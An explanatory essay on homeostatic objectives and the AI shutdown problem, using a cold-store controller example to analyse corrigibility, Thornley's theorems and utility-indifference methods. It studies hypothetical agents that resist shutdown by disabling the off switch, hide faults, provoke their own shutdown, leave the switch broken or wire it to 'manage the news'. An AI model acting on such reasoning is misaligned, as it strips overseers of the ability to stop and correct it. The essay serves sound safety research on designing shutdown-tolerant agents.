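# Homeostatic objectives for AI agents that tolerate interruption, handover and shutdown

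## What is a homeostatic objective, and why might an agent that has one resist being switched off?

A homeostatic objective is the goal of keeping something at a target level. The term comes from biology, where homeostasis is the process by which an animal stays alive by holding its temperature, salt and water within narrow bounds. A thermostat does a similar job for a room. Some people working on AI safety argue that designers should give this kind of goal to artificial agents, which are systems that choose their own actions in pursuit of some end. An agent that aims for enough of something looks less dangerous than one that aims for as much as possible. It also looks easier to switch off, since an agent with nothing left to gain has no obvious reason to resist.

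That last claim is true of only some homeostatic objectives, depending mostly on what happens to the maintained quantity when nobody is looking after it.

### Set points, penalties and mandates

The set point is the target level. The deviation penalty is how much the objective penalizes distance from the set point per unit of time. It applies equally in both directions, so for a cold store with a set point of 4 °C, 2 °C is as bad as 6 °C. The mandate is the task of keeping the variable at its set point, together with the period for which somebody has given the task. "Keep the store at 4 °C until Friday" and "keep the store at 4 °C" are different mandates, even though the thermometer and the penalty are the same.

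Many homeostatic objectives cover several variables at once. The standard form squares each distance, multiplies it by a weight, adds up the results and takes the negative:

U = −[w₁(x₁ − s₁)² + w₂(x₂ − s₂)² + …]

Here x is the current level of a variable, s is its set point and w is its weight, or its importance relative to the other variables. The best possible score is zero. Squaring makes one large miss worse than several small ones. If every weight is 1, a single variable 4 units from its set point adds a penalty of 16, while four variables each 1 unit away add a total of 4, so the agent first attends to the variable furthest from its set point.

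*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (Pihlakas and the forum user Three Laws, 2025) contrasts homeostatic objectives with the usual picture of an AI agent as a maximiser. An agent that maximises paperclips always has a reason to make one more, whereas an agent that wants 100 paperclips loses points if it has 101. Each variable in a homeostatic objective also has its own set point, so a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another, just as extra food does not relieve thirst.

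A homeostatic agent still maximises something, a score with a ceiling, so the contrast is real but easy to overstate. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) makes the link exact for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. It defines the drive as the distance from the set point, and the reward at each step as the fall in the drive. Rewards are discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes each step count for less than the one before. For any path that ends at the set point, the discounted sum of rewards equals the starting drive minus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of deviations, so the path with the most reward is also the path with the least discounted deviation. Without discounting (γ = 1), the rewards cancel, and every path that ends at the set point gets the same total however long it spent away. An undiscounted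 example, such as the cold-store one below, therefore has to penalise the deviation itself, hour by hour.

### Interruption, handover and shutdown

A homeostatic agent can respond differently to interruption, handover and shutdown. An interruption stops the agent temporarily. A handover stops the agent and passes the upkeep to a successor, which may be another agent or a person. A shutdown stops the agent permanently. Whether a shutdown includes a handover can affect the agent's score more than the shutdown itself.

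Interruption, handover and shutdown are events, but some of the literature uses related words for properties of an agent. Stuart Armstrong's *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents* (2016) calls an agent interruptible if, as it learns, its behaviour converges on what would be best if no further interruptions were coming. It calls an agent corrigible if the agent wants neither to avoid nor to trigger changes to its values.

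Shutting down an agent also means stopping everything it has started. *Human Control* (2023) formally defines a system as shut down only when any subagents have shut down too. An agent that launches a copy of itself and then becomes inactive has therefore not shut down while the copy is still running.

Finally, stops differ in the state they leave a system in. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares the red button beside an escalator, which is generally safe to press, with a process plant, which needs an ordered sequence of steps because an abrupt stop can cause the release that the operators meant to prevent. The European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to "come to a halt in a safe state", but, as Perez points out, it doesn't define a safe state. A cold store's controller is easy to halt, but the store is more like the plant because its contents start to warm once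 the controller stops.

### The case for natural interruptibility

An agent cannot pursue any goal while it is switched off, so staying on is useful to it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) concludes that an agent therefore has an incentive to ignore, avoid or sabotage requests to shut down.

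Whether a particular agent acts on that incentive depends on what else it wants. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the argument usually jumps from "staying on helps with one goal" to "staying on helps with everything the agent cares about". An agent might also care about people's preferences, and staying on against orders would go against those. He asks anyone who concludes that an agent will resist to first state their assumptions about what its goals are and how much weight each has. This seems fair, and a homeostatic objective is specific enough for us to do so.

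Pihlakas thinks this worry largely does not apply to homeostatic agents. He gives three reasons, condensed from blog posts going back to 2017. First, once every variable is close enough to its set point, the agent is at equilibrium and stays idle instead of looking for further improvements. Second, it is designed to expect its set points to change, so a new instruction from a person is an ordinary event that starts another limited piece of work. Third, it need not plan indefinitely far ahead, because long speculation about set points that may change is often counterproductive. An agent at equilibrium therefore has no strong incentive to prevent new goals or tasks from arising.

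Pihlakas adds that if one of the agent's several objectives is to be agreeable and to avoid harming its operators, that objective works as a partial off switch that is always present. He still allows what he calls civilised resistance, such as a few honest counterarguments before the agent complies.

### Where resting at equilibrium stops being enough

The first supporting argument relies on an example of a task that can be finished. An agent that has made 100 paperclips can stop working because the paperclips stay made, even if somebody switches it off.

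Many variables change even when the agent does nothing. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) trained simulated agents to share food, using the squared form of the penalty. In one of its simulations, each agent's energy falls by 0.003 at every step and rises by 0.1 when it eats. The episode ends if any agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. An agent that starts at its set point of zero and never eats leaves that range on step 334. So an agent whose energy is at its set point still has to keep eating for as long as the simulation runs.

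The argument for natural interruptibility needs the stronger of two senses of equilibrium, in which the state lasts without the agent's work. A box of paperclips stays as it is by itself, but a cold store in a warm building stays at 4 °C only because something is pumping heat out of it. An agent that runs the pump meets its objective only while it keeps working, and shutdown ends that work.

At any one moment the penalty has a practical limit, because an unattended store gets no warmer than its surroundings, but the total over the mandate is unlimited unless the mandate itself is limited. Pihlakas includes a similar problem in his list of open problems, under rate-limited objectives. He notes that a homeostatic objective can be bounded at each moment and yet "unbounded across time", as when a person's need for novelty, satisfied today, returns tomorrow. He also lists the tension between interruptibility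 and getting work done, and mentions the known risk that a system becomes too important to shut down. He tentatively suggests throttling such systems gradually, so that the command to stop becomes a command to "chill down a bit". He does not connect these two problems to the claim about natural interruptibility, but both are directly relevant to it.

An exchange under the post shows the same gap. A commenter imagines an agent whose goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, and which is too lazy to build a fortress around it. The agent could still rent a server and run a copy of itself without the laziness, and the copy would guard the bin constantly. Pihlakas answers that homeostasis was meant to be one of several required properties, not sufficient alone, that launching such a copy takes resources, and that the main agent would be accountable for what the copy did. He adds that someone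 who orders 100 paperclips probably expects authorised people to take them away afterwards, so the count need not stay at 100. This last point is a good answer for a delivery, but it doesn't cover upkeep, because the person who asked for 4 °C wants the temperature to stay there.

Upkeep is even more closely tied to survival when the variables are inside the agent, such as its own battery charge. *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment* (Yoshida, 2018) starts with the homeostat, a machine that learns to stabilise its own essential variables, and redefines its objective as maximising the probability of surviving over many steps. Staying on is close to being that agent's goal. The cold-store agent needs to stay on only because the store needs cooling. Its case is more hopeful because a designer may be able to break the connection between cooling the store and keeping the agent on.

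### The cold store

Suppose an agent controls the cooling of a store with a set point of 4 °C (all numbers here are invented). Its hourly penalty is the square of the temperature's deviation from the set point, in degrees. The operators order a shutdown when 24 hours of the agent's mandate remain. The agent can obey, or it can disable the off switch, which adds 20 to its total penalty once. Future penalties are not discounted, so every hour counts equally.

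| Who looks after the store | Deviation from 4 °C | Penalty per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 1 °C | 1 |
| A successor | about 1.4 °C | 2 |
| Nobody | 10 °C (the store is at 14 °C) | 100 |

The example ignores the time that the store takes to warm up. In the base case nobody takes over after the shutdown:

- Resisting scores −20 − (24 × 1) = −44.
- Complying scores −(24 × 100) = −2,400.

An agent that picks the higher score resists, because resisting scores 2,356 higher. Disabling the switch would have to lower its score by more than 2,376 before obeying became the better choice. This result requires only the penalty, the 24 hours and a correct belief about what happens to an unattended store, not a fear of death or a desire for power.

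If the store held its temperature without help, the same agent would behave as Pihlakas expects. The penalty would be 1 per hour whether the agent was on or off. Complying would score −24 and resisting would score −44, so the agent would comply. His first supporting argument therefore holds for variables that stay where the agent leaves them.

The second support is that the agent expects its set points to change. Whether this helps depends on which set point the agent uses to judge the future. Suppose the operators want to raise the target from 4 °C to 8 °C, and blocking the change would again add 20 points to the agent's penalty. If the agent judges the coming day by the old set point, it expects a penalty of at least 16 points an hour under the new one, or 384 in all, against 44 if it blocks the change, so it blocks it. If it judges each hour by whichever set point is then in force, it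 has no reason to object, but it does have a reason to influence the operators' choice. At a set point of 14 °C the store would need no cooling and the penalty would be zero, so persuading the operators to choose 14 °C would reduce the agent's penalty by 24 points. Pihlakas wants an agent that neither resists such changes nor induces them, which matches Armstrong's definition of corrigibility. The squared penalty alone does not produce this property, and he concedes that the details still need working out and testing.

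A good homeostatic agent will plan far ahead, even if the third support is right that it need not. Yoshida and colleagues describe a simulation in which a bell warns a simulated animal of coming cold. The animal learns to shiver when it hears the bell, before the cold arrives, because a small deviation now prevents a larger one later. A notice of shutdown warns the cold-store agent in a similar way, and paying 20 to disable the switch follows the same logic as shivering early. The analogy is imperfect because the animal learned over repeated trials and no agent can rehearse its own permanent shutdown, but an agent that already has a model of the store would not need to rehearse.

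A designer could make the agent short-sighted. *Corrigibility Transformation* notes that goals which look at most one time step ahead are often corrigible, but at the expense of performance. In the cold store example, an agent that looks even one hour ahead would resist, since the penalty is 21 for resisting and 100 for complying. The example exaggerates this because it ignores how slowly a real store warms. In a real store, an agent that looked only an hour ahead would foresee little of the damage and might well comply. But it would also do its job worse, because it wouldn't cool the store before a hot afternoon.

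That leaves the objective of being agreeable, the kind of competing goal Thorstad has in mind. It can make the agent obey if its weight is large enough. A one-time penalty for disobedience would have to exceed 2,356, and this threshold rises by 99 with every further hour of the mandate. Even a penalty of 10,000, which looks large, would be too small once the mandate had a little over four days to run. An hourly penalty, which is the natural form for a homeostatic objective, avoids that problem. It must be just over 98 an hour in the base case, so the designer has to know roughly how bad it is to leave the store unattended before setting it. If the surroundings turn out to be warmer than 14 °C, that penalty is too low.

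### Four ways to remove the reason

The figure of −2,400 depends on four conditions: the mandate has 24 hours left, the score includes hours when the agent is off, nobody takes over the store, and the result of being off is penalised as a failure. A designer could try to change any of these.

One approach limits the mandate in time, so the agent has less upkeep left to protect when it is told to stop. Another scores only the hours when the agent is running, so the temperature after a shutdown doesn't affect the score. A third counts a successor's upkeep as success, so the agent loses little or nothing when a competent successor takes over. The last treats "off" as an acceptable state in its own right, so an agent that has stopped on request already satisfies its objective.

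Any of the four can also go too far and give the agent a reason to cause its own shutdown, so a formal test is needed alongside the arithmetic.

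## What must a design do to count as tolerating shutdown?

The cold-store arithmetic shows when an agent has a reason to resist shutdown, but not how an agent without that reason should behave. "Lets people switch it off" is too loose a description, because an agent could obey the switch every time and still hide its faults to avoid being switched off, or let the food spoil to get itself switched off.

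### What the literature asks for

The usual starting point is the list of requirements in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which uses "corrigible" more broadly than Armstrong does. A corrigible agent in this sense at least tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new subsystems or rewrites itself.

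They then narrow the problem to a single shutdown button and set out five desiderata for the agent's utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes. The function should give the agent a reason to shut down when somebody presses the button, but no reason to prevent the press or cause it. The agent should want to build other agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should carry out its ordinary task. Nayebi (2026) still uses these five desiderata to define corrigibility.

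Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, uses a shorter version. He wants agents that shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. He sets aside the wider sense of corrigibility, which also includes repairing the button and building obedient subagents.

Both versions set requirements for the agent's reasons as well as its conduct. Soares and colleagues consider penalizing the agent for blocking the button, but reject this because an agent that would still gain from an unpressed button has a reason to look for ways to keep it unpressed that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. By this standard, the hourly penalty for disobedience in the cold store (just over 98 points) falls short,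 because it outweighs the agent's reason to resist without removing it. That might be good enough in practice, but it is a weaker result.

### A checklist

The requirements come down to six tests, and upkeep calls for one more.

1. The agent stops when told, and so does everything it has started.
2. It does not prevent the order, whether by cutting a wire, hiding a fault or misleading the operators.
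3. It does not cause the order, whether by pressing the switch itself or by provoking somebody else to press it.
4. It keeps the switch working, and repairs it or reports the fault when it breaks.
5. It passes these traits to any agent it builds.
6. It works well otherwise.
7. It leaves the maintained variable in acceptable condition. (Neither paper contains this test. It is added here for upkeep.)

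People disagree most about test 3. Soares and colleagues include it because an agent that wants to be shut down but can't reach its own button might do harm to get its programmers to press it. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, think this problem is not so serious, and they recommend building agents that want to shut down. Thorstad drops the requirement from his own version because he doesn't assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when carrying on would lead to catastrophe. *Human Control* goes further with a standard called shutdown instructability. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) summarises this standard as requiring the agent to ensure that it receives a shutdown command whenever the expected utility of not shutting down is negative.

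Distinguishing between reporting a problem and provoking a shutdown resolves much of this disagreement. A cold-store agent should tell the operators that its thermometer has failed, even though doing so makes a shutdown order more likely. Test 3 is meant to exclude only provocation, such as letting the store warm up to alarm the operators.

Test 7 has some precedent. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if the shutdown order arrives while it is putting up a building. Dropping control of its heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but first taking down everything it has started would keep parts of it active for hours or days. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires that people can safely turn the agent off. In *Human Control*, an agent solves the shutdown problem only if the expected utility for the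 human is at least zero, so a store full of spoiled food would presumably count against it.

Upkeep tasks need a separate test for handover, because an agent running a cold store passes test 1 if it stops as soon as it is told to, even if nobody takes over.

But if the designer lets the agent stay on until the store is in good condition without it, the agent could delay shutdown indefinitely, since in a warm building that moment may never come. Test 7 should therefore apply to the whole arrangement, including the people and any backup equipment, and should never entitle the agent to delay. Soares and colleagues see a similar danger in telling an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs", because it might use valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

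### Leave, Prevent or Press

Tests 2 and 3 are hard to pass together. Thornley's First Theorem makes the difficulty exact.

The setting is a moment at which the agent can influence whether somebody presses its shutdown button. It has three options:

- Leave: it does nothing to the button, and expects a press with probability g.
- Prevent: it tries to stop the press, which lowers the probability to f.
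- Press: it tries to bring the press about, which raises the probability to h. (Thornley calls this option Cause; Press is Thorstad's name for it.)

So f < g < h, and all three are the agent's own estimates. After a press, the agent shuts down immediately. The choice affects only the chance of a press. It carries no penalty and doesn't change what would happen with or without a press.

Thornley then makes six assumptions about the agent. He states them for lotteries, meaning prospects that lead to different futures with different probabilities.

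1. Option Set Independence. Which of two prospects the agent prefers does not depend on what else is on offer.
2. Transitivity. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
3. Better Chances. It prefers A to B exactly when it would rather have a higher chance of A and a correspondingly lower chance of B.
4. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries. If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't care how probability is divided between them.
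5. Backward Induction. It thinks at least one step ahead, predicts what it would then choose or get, and judges its present options by those predictions.
6. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. It does not mind tampering as such. Two futures that differ only in whether it tampered are equally good to it.

The proof starts with the futures in which the agent is stopped, one for each option. These differ only in what the agent did about the button, so by assumptions 4 and 6 the agent is indifferent between them. It is likewise indifferent between the futures in which it keeps running. By transitivity, if the agent prefers running to being stopped after one option, it has the same preference after every option.

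The agent now looks one step ahead and sees that all three options are gambles on the same two outcomes, at different odds. It follows Better Chances, so it takes the gamble with the best odds of the outcome it prefers, however small the preference. If it prefers to be running, it reliably chooses Prevent, and Thornley calls it shutdown-averse. If it prefers to be stopped, it reliably chooses Press, and he calls it shutdown-seeking.

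An agent with no preference either way escapes this conclusion, but Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that such agents are rare among useful ones. Consider an agent that discovers facts. It might find anywhere from 0 to 5 of them in a short run, and anywhere from 0 to 5 in a long run. To be useful it should prefer more facts to fewer within runs of the same length. That gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent either ranks or is exactly indifferent between any two prospects, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. (An agent with incomplete preferences, which leaves some pairs unranked, avoids this result.)

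Thornley's Third Theorem shows that a patient agent may tamper with shutdown even when it has to give something up to do so. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. If an idle step before shutdown makes no difference to it, it will also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step. More patient agents will give up more. Designers can't remove this patience without making the agent less useful, as with the cold-store agent that couldn't prepare for a hot afternoon.

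Thornley looks for an assumption that a useful agent could do without. An agent that violated Backward Induction wouldn't think even one step ahead, and one that violated Better Chances would fail at the most basic kind of choice under uncertainty. Assumption 6 is the natural candidate to drop, since designers could try to train an agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that this is enough, for two reasons. The agent may learn to avoid only the tricks that came up in training, and still set up a decoy button or enlist another agent to block the real button. Or the dislike may be strong enough in training but later be outweighed by a much larger gain.

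### The knife edge in the cold store

The cold-store agent fits the theorem closely. It ranks futures by a single expected total, so it satisfies the first four assumptions, and it plans ahead. Its score depends only on temperatures, so tampering does not in itself lower the score.

Suppose 24 hours of the mandate remain and nobody has ordered a shutdown yet. The agent estimates a 50% chance that someone will. It could lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, and we assume for now that doing either carries no penalty. As before, the remaining day scores −24 if the agent runs and −2,400 if it is stopped and nobody takes over.

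| Option | Chance of shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 50% | −1,212 |
| Prevent | 10% | −261.6 |
| Press | 90% | −2,162.4 |

Prevent scores about 950 points higher than Leave, so a 20-point deduction doesn't change which option is better. The agent fails test 2 before anyone has given an order.

With this objective alone, and no successor, the agent would never be shutdown-seeking as long as it understands its own equipment, because it can always leave the pump idle and do no worse than an unattended store. It can become shutdown-seeking when a designer tries to cancel its aversion to shutdown by adding a fixed reward for shutting down once the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues prove that if the reward is too low, the agent will accept some loss elsewhere to make the press less likely, and if it is too high, the agent will do so to make the press more likely.

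In the cold store, the payoff that balances the two futures is 2,376, because −2,400 + 2,376 = −24. Suppose the designer sets exactly that, and then the weather changes:

- With the surroundings at 15 °C, an unattended store is 11 degrees off and costs 121 an hour. Being stopped scores −2,904 + 2,376 = −528, against −24 for running, so the agent is shutdown-averse.
- With the surroundings at 13 °C, the cost is 81 an hour. Being stopped scores −1,944 + 2,376 = +432, so the agent is shutdown-seeking.

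One degree either way is enough. The passing of time has the same effect, since every hour lowers the balancing payoff by 99. If tampering in either direction is sure to work but loses the agent 20 points, the designer has 20 points of slack on each side. That slack is gone in about twelve minutes, after which the agent would accept the 20-point loss to have itself switched off. Soares and colleagues note that a roughly correct payoff may do when manipulation means a large loss for the agent, but that it has to be more exact as that loss shrinks.

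*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, looks back on this line of work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and two of his co-authors worked. It argues that balancing the two scores can work for a moment but not much longer, because any setback makes carrying on less attractive and the agent then tries to get the button pressed. In the cold store, a failing pump might let the temperature settle at 9 °C even with the agent running. The penalty would be 25 an hour, or 600 over the day, compared with 24 for being stopped with the payoff. The agent would therefore prefer to be off just when the food most needs attention. Utility indifference is meant to prevent this by recalculating the payoff as conditions change.

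### What changes once somebody asks

Thorstad doesn't dispute the proof, but he thinks the theorem covers only what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop, while the practical worry is about agents that people have told to shut down. He gives the example of his dog picking up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat the thing than not, but once he tells it to drop the thing, it would rather do that.

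He therefore adds a step to the model in which a person may request a shutdown before the agent chooses between Leave, Prevent and Press. The request can matter in two ways.

The agent may take a shutdown request as evidence that something bad will happen if it carries on, and so come to prefer being stopped. The off-switch game is a formal model of an agent that learns in this way. All six assumptions can still hold, and the theorem then implies that the agent will choose Press. That would fail test 3 on a strict reading, but helping to bring about a shutdown that someone has already asked for is close to simple obedience.

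Or the agent may care about the request itself. An agent that respects people's wishes will not be indifferent between a future in which it complied with a request to stop and one in which it tampered with the button instead. Such an agent violates assumption 6, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Thornley's doubts about trained aversions seem to apply here too, since respect for requests could also turn out too narrow or too weak. Thorstad replies that designers need to train this aversion only if the agent is otherwise disposed to resist, and that this premise needs an argument. He argues that it may well be hard to build an agent that always does what people want, but an agent that falls short of this could still care enough about them to heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

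This is a persuasive reply to the general claim that advanced agents will resist shutdown, but it gives less reason to think an agent would pass test 2. An agent that hides a fault so that nobody thinks of switching it off is acting before there is any request to learn from or respect. To pass, an agent would have to respect wishes that people have not yet expressed.

An agent whose only objective is the deviation penalty has little reason to obey a shutdown order. It gives no weight to the request itself, because ignoring an order does not change the temperature. It can only use the order as evidence about the temperature. Suppose it suspects that the operators want it off because its thermometer is faulty and it is really holding the store at −8 °C. That is 12 degrees off and carries a penalty of 144 an hour, which is worse than leaving the store unattended. Since disabling the switch adds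 a penalty of 20, the agent would comply once it was about 69% sure that the thermometer was faulty in this way. Even then, it would rather fix the thermometer and carry on, if it could. If the operators want it off because refrigerant is leaking into a neighbour's flat, the agent has no reason to comply, because its score does not include harm to the neighbour.

Thorstad wants a defence of the assumption that agents will be largely unconcerned with human preferences. That assumption is true of this agent by construction. A designer who wants to use his reply has to add concern for requests to the temperature objective, which brings back the problem of how much weight to give that concern.

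## Can compensation make the agent indifferent to being stopped?

Utility indifference replaces the fixed payoff with one that changes with conditions. If somebody stops the agent, it receives the total payoff it would have expected from continuing.

### A payoff that keeps up

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. An AI that minded being destroyed would first take control of the detonator. Armstrong wants an AI that doesn't care whether the explosives go off. It might still turn against people, but it would have no reason to deal with the detonator first. He also wants a method that works when nobody understands the AI's utility function well enough to choose a payoff by hand.

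He takes an event X with two outcomes. In the cold store, X = 1 could mean that the agent stops and X = 0 that it keeps running. He then groups the possible futures by their history up to X. Within each group, U(E₁) is the expected score if X = 1 and U(E₀) is the expected score if X = 0. Futures in which the agent keeps running keep their original score, u. Futures in which it stops get a new one:

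v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

Subtracting U(E₁) takes away what the agent expects from being stopped, and adding U(E₀) gives it what it would have expected from carrying on. The two averages then match within every group, so changing the probability of X doesn't affect the agent's expected score.

With 24 hours left, the compensation is 2,376, the same as the fixed payoff. Resisting brings no compensation and still scores −44, while the score for complying is now −24, so the agent complies.

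Unlike the fixed payoff, the compensation adjusts when conditions change:

| Situation | Score if running | Score if stopped, uncompensated | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours left, surroundings at 14 °C | −24 | −2,400 | 2,376 |
| 23 hours left | −23 | −2,300 | 2,277 |
| 24 hours left, surroundings at 15 °C | −24 | −2,904 | 2,880 |
| 24 hours left, failing pump holds only 9 °C | −600 | −2,400 | 1,800 |

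Before anyone has given an order, Leave, Prevent and Press all have the same expected score. If tampering lowers the agent's score at all, Leave is best. Thornley's First Theorem doesn't apply, because it concerns agents that prefer running to being stopped, or being stopped to running.

Designers could instead leave the score alone and make the agent believe that nobody will ever stop it. *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a forum discussion of Armstrong's idea, warns against this because the agent would have to believe something impossible and would still prefer one outcome to the other. If it discovered that people had altered its beliefs, it might change them back.

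Armstrong recommends tying X to something like a quantum measurement, so that its probability stays constant. This also avoids a technical problem. If the agent learns that X = 0 cannot happen, U(E₀) becomes an average over no futures, and the calculation divides zero by zero. A person pressing a button is less suitable, because an agent can often influence whether it happens.

### Hearing the order and obeying it

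Soares and colleagues adapt the method to a shutdown button. In their model the agent takes an action a₁, observes whether somebody has pressed the button, and then takes a second action. It has a normal objective, U_N, and a shutdown objective, U_S. If nobody presses the button, its score is U_N. If somebody does, its score is U_S + f(a₁), where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

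E is the expected value. The compensation f depends on what the agent did before the press but not on how it responds afterwards.

This is why the agent needs a separate shutdown objective. If it were scored only on temperature and received its 2,376 points on hearing the order, it could then disable the switch and keep running, for a total of 2,376 − 20 − 24 = 2,332. U_S therefore has to make stopping the better response, for example by deducting 10,000 points if the agent keeps running after a press. That penalty alone would make the agent obey the order but would leave it with a reason to prevent the order, which the compensation removes.

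Soares and colleagues prove that, once somebody presses the button, the agent acts as if U_S were its only objective. They also prove that, before the press, it will not give up any U_N merely to change the probability of a press.

### What the agent stops paying for

The same proof also implies that, until someone presses the button, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that is certain nobody will. This is a drawback because such an agent makes no preparations for being stopped.

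Suppose the off switch is broken and repairing it would lower the agent's score by 1 point. The agent expects −24 if it leaves the switch broken and −25 if it repairs it, whether or not anybody then uses the switch. It therefore leaves the switch broken and fails test 4 on the checklist.

Suppose the agent could give up 5 points to install a back-up cooler that would hold an unattended store at 6 °C. The penalty after a shutdown would fall from 100 an hour to 4, or from 2,400 to 96 over the day. An uncompensated agent facing a 50% chance of shutdown would install it, because its expected score would rise from −1,212 to −65. The compensated agent would not, because every point the cooler saves after a shutdown is taken off its compensation. With the cooler, its expected score before compensation is −29 if it runs and −101 if it is stopped, so the compensation falls to 72 and the total is −29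 either way. Without the cooler, the total is −24 either way.

Compensation removes the agent's reason to resist being stopped by making it indifferent to what happens to the store afterwards. This is a serious drawback for upkeep, because test 7 requires the store to be in acceptable condition after the agent has gone.

LessWrong's *Utility indifference* attributes the problem to the minus sign in the formula and offers the rule of thumb "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". Anything that makes a shutdown more disastrous lowers the expected value of U_S, so the compensation rises by the same amount.

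The agent is just as careless about what it builds. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing the software for heavy machinery on a construction site, where it would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop safely when somebody presses the button. In the cold store, it would choose a pump program that ignores the off switch over one that responds to it if doing so saved a single point, so it fails tests 1 and 5. Soares and colleagues think this will be hard to fix, because compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown is central to the method. They report that the version in Armstrong (2015), *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, avoids this failure, but that the agent still acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles as a result.

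Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, explain how changing an agent's score can have the same effect as giving it a false belief. An agent that gets a fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads, whatever it has bet, will bet on tails at any odds, as if it were certain of tails, because its bet affects its reward only when the coin lands tails. They call this effective disbelief, and prove the equivalence for events whose probability the agent cannot influence.

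### Managing the news

The compensation formula has another flaw. Its first term, E[U_N | no press; a₁], averages only over the futures in which nobody presses the button, so the agent can raise this average by making sure that somebody or something presses the button in the bad futures.

Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that gives the agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button when the coin lands tails. An unpressed button would then mean heads, so the formula assigns 10 to the no-press case, and the compensation brings the other case up to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, because doing so raises its expected score from 5 to 10. It acts to receive good news without making the good outcome any more likely, a kind of reasoning the philosopher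 David Lewis called "managing the news."

The cold-store agent can do the same thing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the pump is about to fail, in which case the store will settle at 9 °C. Running for the day would then score −600 instead of −24, so the agent expects −312. If it wires the off switch to trip whenever the pump fails, an untripped switch means a working pump, and the agent expects −24 whether or not the switch trips. It would give up as many as 288 points to install the wiring. But the wiring shuts off the controller when the store is at 9 °C and badly needs attention, and the store then warms to 14 °C. If nobody would otherwise have stopped the agent, the average temperature penalty rises from 312 to 1,212.

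The agent can also have a reason to prevent a shutdown that would follow good news. If the operators plan to switch the agent off for servicing only when the pump is working well, an unpressed button means that the pump has failed. The agent would give up as many as 288 points to get them to drop the plan.

Armstrong's original formula is less exposed to this because it calculates compensation separately for each history. If the pump has already failed, the agent receives −600 whether it runs or stops. But if the switch is wired to trip after every failure, there is no future in which the pump has failed and the agent keeps running, so the formula divides zero by zero.

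### Which variants repair which failure

LessWrong describes a variant that drops the compensation and gives the two cases fixed weights, such as 0.75 for no press and 0.25 for a press:

E[U | a] = 0.75 × E[U_N | no press; a] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press; a]

The agent can't gain by making a press more or less likely, because the weights stay the same. A quarter of its score depends on how well a shutdown goes, so it also has a reason to prepare for one. It would buy the cooler, and repair the switch if it needed a working one to obey. However, the formula still averages over futures in which nobody presses the button, so the agent can "manage the news" by arranging for the button to be pressed in futures that would lower that average.

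Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem. Causal indifference, which *Human Control* credits to Taylor (2016), does so by replacing "given that nobody presses the button" with "if we set the button to unpressed". Finding the button unpressed can be evidence that the pump is working, but setting it to unpressed in the calculation is not, so the agent gains nothing from wiring up the switch. Causal indifference also gives weight to the case where somebody presses the button, so the agent prepares for it.

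Armstrong and O'Rourke keep the compensation but pay it once, just after the agent changes from one reward function, R, to another, R′:

C = V*(R) − V(R′)

V*(R) is the most the agent could still have expected under R, and V(R′) is what it now expects under R′. Both are calculated from what has happened so far. If the pump has failed, the payment reflects that, so tripping the switch brings no benefit. But until the change, the agent acts only to maximise R, so it still makes no preparations.

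The table compares these methods in the cold store, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 for both fixed weights and causal indifference. The comparison assumes a working pump for the cooler and a 50% chance of pump failure for the wiring.

| Method | Most the agent would pay for the back-up cooler | Most it would pay to make the switch trip when the pump fails |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation (Soares and colleagues) | 0 | 288 |
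| Payment after the change (Armstrong and O'Rourke) | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed weights (LessWrong) | 576 | 216 |
| Causal indifference | 576 | 0 |

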